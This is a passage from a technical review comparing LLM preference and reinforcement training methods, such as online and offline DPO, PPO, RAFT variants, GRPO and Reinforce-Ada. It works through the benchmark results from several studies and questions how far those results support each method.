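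In practice, both responses come from the same model, with no separate exploring policy. They are the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest. Dong and colleagues treat the gap between these scores as a proxy for uncertainty and say that the theoretical guarantee still applies. This is doubtful, because a wide gap may mean that the reward model is quite sure of its ranking. Such a pair can be useful for training the policy while revealing almost nothing new about what people want.

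The reward model also stays fixed throughout, so, as with RAFT, further rounds produce new responses but can't correct the reward model's errors. *Iterative Preference Learning* calls training offline when it uses no new human feedback, and by that definition the Workflow is offline.

### Results

In AlpacaEval-2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an earlier GPT-4 version. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. On this measure, the SFT model had a win rate of 10.2%, compared with 22.5% for the model trained with offline DPO and 31.3% for the model trained with the online recipe. The online model also had a win rate of 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts.

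RLHFlow later published its own tests of the released models, with slightly different scores:

| Model | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC (science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.5 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| After online training | 30.9 | 82.1 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 70.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 51.7 |

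None of these scores fell during online training, so the table shows no sign of an alignment tax. But it doesn't cover translation or reading comprehension, the abilities that declined in the study by Lin and colleagues.

The TruthfulQA gain should be treated with caution because UltraFeedback, which supplied both comparisons for the reward model and prompts for the policy, took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. Dong and colleagues warn about overfitting to benchmarks. The chat results carry a related risk. GPT-4 judged the final answers and had also labelled much of the reward model's training data, so a model could do well by learning GPT-4's preferences.

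### Length and the choice of reward model

Repeated training tends to make answers longer, partly because reward models are biased towards length. To counter this, the team tried subtracting 0.001 points per character from the reward. They also reran the training with UltraRM-13B, whose scores correlate more strongly with length (0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 for their own reward model).

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length | GSM8K |
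|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 |
| Same, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 |

The length penalty produced the best AlpacaEval-2 score and the worst Arena-Hard score. Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard rewards wordiness and needs a length correction as well. That is plausible, but the shorter answers may also have omitted things the harder prompts required.

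The last row matters more to the case for online training. With UltraRM-13B, the online recipe scored 20.7% on AlpacaEval-2, below offline DPO's 22.5%. Changing the reward model shifted the score by 10.6 points, more than the 8.8-point difference between offline DPO and the full online recipe. Collecting fresh responses therefore does not make up for a weaker reward model.

### How strong is the case for online data?

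The 8.8-point gap does not isolate the effect of fresher data, because the online model also used different prompts and another source of labels, and trained for longer. The offline model made one pass over a dataset called Nectar.

The choice of dataset alone can have a large effect. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used offline DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets. The model scored 47.8 on instruction following with Nectar and 52.8 with the best version of UltraFeedback. A stronger offline dataset might therefore have closed part of the gap in the Workflow results. The earlier 3-billion-parameter experiment is better evidence that fresh data helps, because it kept the number of labels equal.

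Later work mostly agrees. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online preference training may often do better, but argues that offline methods still deserve study. The clear exception is *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, in which offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there. Online DPO, with 16 responses per prompt and the same reward model, stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much less stable.

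The explanation in *CroCo* is that online training lets the policy keep adapting to the reward model's errors, whereas an offline dataset uses the reward model only once. This fits the poor result with UltraRM-13B, but it can't be a general rule, because the Workflow also relied on an external reward model and did well. That is possibly because the Workflow collected data in just three large rounds, which gave the policy fewer chances to adapt to the reward model's errors.

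### DPO against PPO

The Workflow results don't establish whether repeated DPO is as good as PPO, because the PPO models they include came from other groups that used different data. Dong and colleagues left PPO to future research.

Two independent studies compared PPO and DPO more directly, and PPO did better in both. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested the two methods on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and also tried an iterative form of DPO. They report that PPO outperformed the other alignment methods in every experiment. On the CodeContest programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system.

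Their theoretical argument resembles the one in *Iterative Preference Learning*. In their example, the starting model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset has a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as long as the second response has zero probability, so the trained model may give the third a probability of 0.9. PPO can't do this, because the KL penalty rules out any response that the starting model would never give. The example is extreme, since real language models give almost every response some small probability. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

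Xu and colleagues also had to tune PPO to make it perform well. Using large batches, rescaling the advantages, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy all helped. PPO may therefore have lost some earlier comparisons, including the one with RAFT, because it was poorly tuned.

The margin in the other study was small. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and PPO on five datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO came out ahead on all five, by 0.7 points on average:

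| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The choice of data made far more difference, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across the preference datasets. This is good evidence for Dong's broader view that the training samples matter more than the algorithm. The results on reward models give less support to the Workflow's lesson. A much larger reward model raised PPO's maths score from 53.0 to 58.0, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

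Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO, so PPO also had the advantage of fresh samples. Their result doesn't show how much of the 0.7-point gap would remain if DPO had fresh samples too. A fair test of the Workflow would give PPO and repeated DPO the same starting model, prompts and reward model, and tune both with equal care. The iterative DPO runs by Xu and colleagues come closest to this test, and they suggest that fresh data alone doesn't make DPO as good as a well-tuned PPO.

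### What RLHFlow released

The team publishes its work under the name RLHFlow. The release includes the training code, the SFT and final models, 179,000 prompts, and several reward models. One of the reward models is pairwise, meaning it takes two answers together and predicts which is better. On a standard test of reward models, it was right on 94.7% of reasoning comparisons, against 86.4% for the ordinary model, which scores each answer separately. The Workflow used the ordinary model anyway, because it needs only K evaluations to rank K responses and makes it easy to add a length penalty.

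By June 2026, the code repository had 544 stars and 48 forks on GitHub. It had not changed since December 2024, but the method has remained in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the same loop, with new responses at every training step, under the name "online DPO". It presents the loop as a middle way between DPO and PPO that needs a reward model but no critic. Members of the RLHFlow group have also applied the method to mathematics, where Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned reward model with rules that check the answer.

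## Whether reasoning models need to train on their wrong answers

When a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can replace the reward model. It compares the policy's final answer with the correct one and returns +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The policy can't raise this reward by adding emoji or writing longer answers, although a response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still earns +1. Such rewards became popular after OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering.

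RAFT discards wrong answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that this does little harm in mathematics. Many researchers had expected more harm, because a wrong answer shows a model what to avoid. Dong and Xiong contributed equally to the paper.

### What each method does with four answers

Reinforce is the basic policy gradient algorithm. It changes the policy in the direction

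r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

which makes an answer more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, draws K answers to each problem and replaces the reward of answer i with

(rᵢ − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards).

The group's average does the job of PPO's critic, so GRPO doesn't need a second network.

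If a model gives four answers to a problem and all are wrong, Reinforce makes all four less likely but doesn't show the model what to do instead. The model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO, because every reward equals the average and so every weight is zero, or under RAFT, because there is no right answer to keep.

If one answer is right, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.87. GRPO gives the right answer a weight of 1.5 / 0.87 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

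| Method | All four wrong | One right, three wrong | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | −1 each | +1 and three of −1 | +1 each |
| Reinforce, mean subtracted | 0 | +1.5 and three of −0.5 | 0 |
| GRPO | 0 | +1.73 and three of −0.58 | 0 |
| RAFT | 0 | +1 and three of 0 | +1 each |
| Reinforce-Rej | 0 | +1 and three of −1 | 0 |

Reinforce-Rej, which the team proposed, is plain Reinforce without the problems that the model gets entirely right or entirely wrong.

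Reinforce learns from wrong answers because they score −1. If they scored 0, it would learn only from correct answers, as RAFT does, and the two methods would be almost the same.

RAFT++ adds two corrections from PPO. Developers often save time by making several updates on each batch of answers, so after the first update the policy differs from the one that generated them. RAFT++ therefore multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight, PPO's probability ratio ρ, and clips that weight, usually at 1.2.

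The importance weights need clipping. Without it, a token whose probability has already risen by half gets an update 1.5 times as strong, which raises its probability further. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT with unclipped importance weights did worse than plain RAFT.

### The Minimalist results

The team trained two models on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each iteration used 1,024 problems with K = 4. The scores below are average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

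| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ trained only on correct answers, yet came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller. It also beat PPO on both. Iterative DPO, the method used in the same group's RLHF Workflow, scored lowest among the trained Qwen models.

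On LLaMA, plain Reinforce did worse than plain RAFT, so training carelessly on wrong answers can be worse than leaving them out. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer is a coarse signal. A solution with nine good steps and one mistake gets the same −1 as a nonsensical one, and Reinforce makes the good steps less likely too.

### Why RAFT++ starts faster and finishes behind

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s policy entropy fell much faster than GRPO's, meaning its answers became less varied.

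Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If it samples four answers, there is about a two in three chance that none will solve the problem by geometry. RAFT++ then makes algebra more likely and everything else, including geometry, less likely. Over many rounds the model can stop using geometry altogether, even on problems where only geometry works. Xiong and colleagues think that training on wrong answers slows this process, because making those answers less likely leaves more probability for alternatives.

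Some of the lost variety may come from practising solved problems rather than from ignoring wrong answers. The table of weights shows that RAFT++ keeps training on problems the model already gets right every time, while GRPO stops. The team's tests also fit this explanation, since entropy results were better when they removed problems with only right answers from Reinforce, as well as those with only wrong answers.

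They also tried raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a technique called "clip higher" from another group's system, DAPO. The limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens, since a token with a probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth anyway. Raising it lets the probability of unusual steps increase more. On LLaMA, this steadied the entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training. That supports the entropy explanation, but GRPO can use the same technique, so the result doesn't show that RAFT++ would match GRPO.

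### Does GRPO gain by ignoring hopeless problems?

Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one step at a time on the LLaMA model to find out why GRPO beats it. Removing problems whose answers were all wrong raised the training reward most, while removing only those whose answers were all right did little. After both kinds were removed, dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO does better because it ignores problems with only wrong answers, and that normalising the rewards hardly matters.

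One of their own variants, which subtracts the group's mean reward, fits this explanation poorly. It gives zero weight to problems where every answer is wrong, just as removing them does, so it should have brought a similar gain. But the reward didn't improve, and the policy moved further from its starting point.

The comparison with GRPO is even stranger, because GRPO is that same variant plus division by the standard deviation. With four answers and two possible rewards, a mixed group's standard deviation can only be 0.87 or 1, so the division changes the relative weight of two problems by at most 15%. The two methods should therefore give similar results, but GRPO scored 4.2 points more than plain Reinforce on this model, while subtracting the mean alone appeared to gain nothing.

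The mean-subtracted variant differs from RLOO only by a constant factor of 4/3, and RLOO beat RAFT in all six of Cohere's comparisons. A difference in settings or ordinary variation between runs therefore seems a more likely explanation than a defect in subtracting the mean.

The experiment shows that filtering helps plain Reinforce. Reinforce-Rej, which differs only in which problems it trains on, beat it by 2.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on LLaMA. Reinforce-Rej also reached GRPO's accuracy while staying closer to the starting model. This is good evidence for Dong's view that sample selection matters, but it doesn't establish that the same filter explains GRPO's success.

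### Spending samples where they teach most

Drawing the same number of answers to every problem favours the easy ones. With 32 draws each, a problem the model solves 64% of the time supplies about 20 right answers, while one it solves 4% of the time supplies about one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the number of draws per problem. Dong was the fourth of its seven authors.

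Their method, GVM-RAFT, tries to make each update less noisy. If problem i has pass rate pᵢ, typical gradient size Gᵢ and nᵢ draws, the noise in the update is at most

Σ Gᵢ² / (pᵢ nᵢ).

For a fixed total number of draws, this is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ / √pᵢ. If the two problems above have equal gradients, the harder one should get four times as many draws, about 51 of the 64 instead of 32. That lowers the bound by 26%. An extra term cuts the allocation for problems with pass rates near zero, which may be too hard for the model or have a wrong reference answer. The team estimates p and G from a first set of samples and updates the allocation every ten training steps.

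On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GVM raised RAFT++'s score across five benchmarks from 36.4 to 39.6, and GRPO's from 38.1 to 40.4. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the final scores changed little, from 49.06 to 49.13 for RAFT++ and from 49.07 to 49.86 for GRPO. The team also reports that GVM made RAFT++ two to four times faster, but measures this in update steps, which leaves out the computation used to generate the first set of samples. The two RAFT++ runs also used different clipping limits, so the GRPO results are clearer evidence of the effect of the allocation itself.

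*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further and revises the lesson of Reinforce-Rej. Dong is one of four equal first authors and, according to the credit statement, "initiated, coordinated, and drove the project". The paper argues that many all-wrong groups are just bad luck. At a pass rate of 10%, eight draws will all fail 43% of the time. (The paper gives 19%, which is the figure for 16 draws.) Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems on one attempt, but 81.3% within 256. A method that discards all-wrong groups therefore loses many problems the model could learn to solve.

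In its best version, Reinforce-Ada keeps drawing answers to a problem until it has enough right ones and enough wrong ones, or has drawn 32. It then trains on four of them, balanced between right and wrong where possible. It compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of all the answers drawn, so the group had evidently not given up subtracting the mean.

The theory behind this replaces the usual goal, the average of the pass rate p across problems, with the average of log p. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 2% on a hard problem then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on an easier one.

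| Model | GRPO, K = 4 | Reinforce-Ada, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5 | 67.6 |

The gains are consistent, but each update took 2.8 times as long on the smallest model and 1.6 times as long on the 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO with K = 16 also reached 47.3 on the smallest model, so much of the benefit comes from drawing more answers, though Reinforce-Ada matched that score with about 8 to 10 draws per problem.

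The balanced version consistently beat one that stopped after finding enough right answers. Wrong answers become rare late in training, so the balanced version draws extra samples to find them. Xiong and colleagues credit those wrong answers with keeping the policy varied. Within the same year, Dong's group had moved from showing how well a model can do without training on its wrong answers to using extra computation to collect more of them.

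### Tests by other groups

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested RAFT on a different task. Their models had to pick the only fully correct program from a set of two to five. Random guessing scores 32.1%. They trained models of three sizes, with 16 responses per prompt and the same number of updates for each method. For RAFT, they used the Minimalist team's code.

| Model size | RAFT | GRPO |
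|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| 7 billion | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| 14 billion | 67.2 | 80.5 |

GRPO beat RAFT by 12 to 13 points at every model size. At 14 billion parameters, it used nearly three times as much compute per step as RAFT, but offline DPO, which also learns from wrong answers, scored 73.9 and used less compute than either. RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell in the larger models, while GRPO's kept rising.

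These RAFT scores come from the best of three versions. At the largest size, training on every right answer scored only 51.2, because easy prompts supplied most of the data. RAFT++ scored 60.4, and keeping at most five right answers per prompt scored 67.2. That cap raised the score by 16 points, more than the 13-point gap that remained between RAFT and GRPO. The result therefore supports Dong's general claim about sample selection, though it is also evidence against RAFT.

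The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave GRPO several later refinements, including clip higher, that their main version of RAFT lacked. They also lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. The gap was smaller with another 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo3, where GRPO led by 76.1 to 70.7. On a test where the wrong programs were nearly right, the 14-billion-parameter models almost tied, at 66.8 and 65.2.

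*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares rejection sampling and GRPO using the same prompts and answer checker. The task is synthetic. For example, a prompt might ask the model to take the integers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them and compute a final number. For rejection sampling, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base in a single round and fine-tuned on all the correct ones. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of rejection sampling on each set of prompts but only one of GRPO, and ran three seeds of each final version.

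| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| 73 sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 |

Rejection sampling barely improved on the base model, which scored 67.3. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest problems. On the 73 prompts, three rounds of rejection sampling, each starting from the latest model, reached 70.1 and closed about 30% of the gap.

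The third row is weak evidence for or against the Minimalist explanation of why GRPO beats Reinforce. Chaudhry kept only prompts with both right and wrong answers in eight trial draws, which are the ones GRPO can learn from, and this didn't help rejection sampling. Rejection sampling never trains on wrong answers, so it couldn't benefit from dropping the all-wrong prompts, and it lost the few right answers that 192 draws had found for some of them. The result does show that this filter can't make rejection sampling work like GRPO.

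Chaudhry doesn't think the study contradicts the Minimalist results, because RAFT++ in those experiments drew new answers at every iteration and used far more problems. The study's baseline also kept every right answer, and only 595 of the 7,961 in the mixed set came from hard prompts. Given the *Aletheia* result, that looks like a serious handicap.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests training on right answers and on wrong answers separately. By Chaudhry's account, training only on right answers improved the first attempt but lowered the chance of success within many attempts, as the entropy explanation predicts. Training only on wrong answers often matched GRPO. This is the most direct challenge to RAFT, because it suggests that the wrong answers RAFT discards can produce most of the improvement on their own.

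A smaller result is more favorable to RAFT, though it comes from Tong Zhang's group. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write computer-checked proofs in physics. It proved 34.0% of the 250 test statements before training, 35.6% after one round of RAFT and 36.4% after GRPO, so the two methods differ by two proofs.

### Why the gap varies so much

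RAFT-style training thus trails GRPO by 0 to 13 points. Stale samples can't fully explain the gap, because the RAFT models in *Aletheia* sampled new answers after every update and still fell far behind.

The number of distinct problems may matter more. The Minimalist team had about 860,000, while *Aletheia*'s training set came from 1,247 programming questions and Chaudhry used at most 100. A model that sees only its right answers to a small set of problems can quickly settle into one way of solving each, and then learn little from new samples. With a huge supply of fresh problems, this takes longer to hold the model back. None of these studies varied only the number of problems, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by running RAFT++ and GRPO on progressively smaller parts of Numina-Math.
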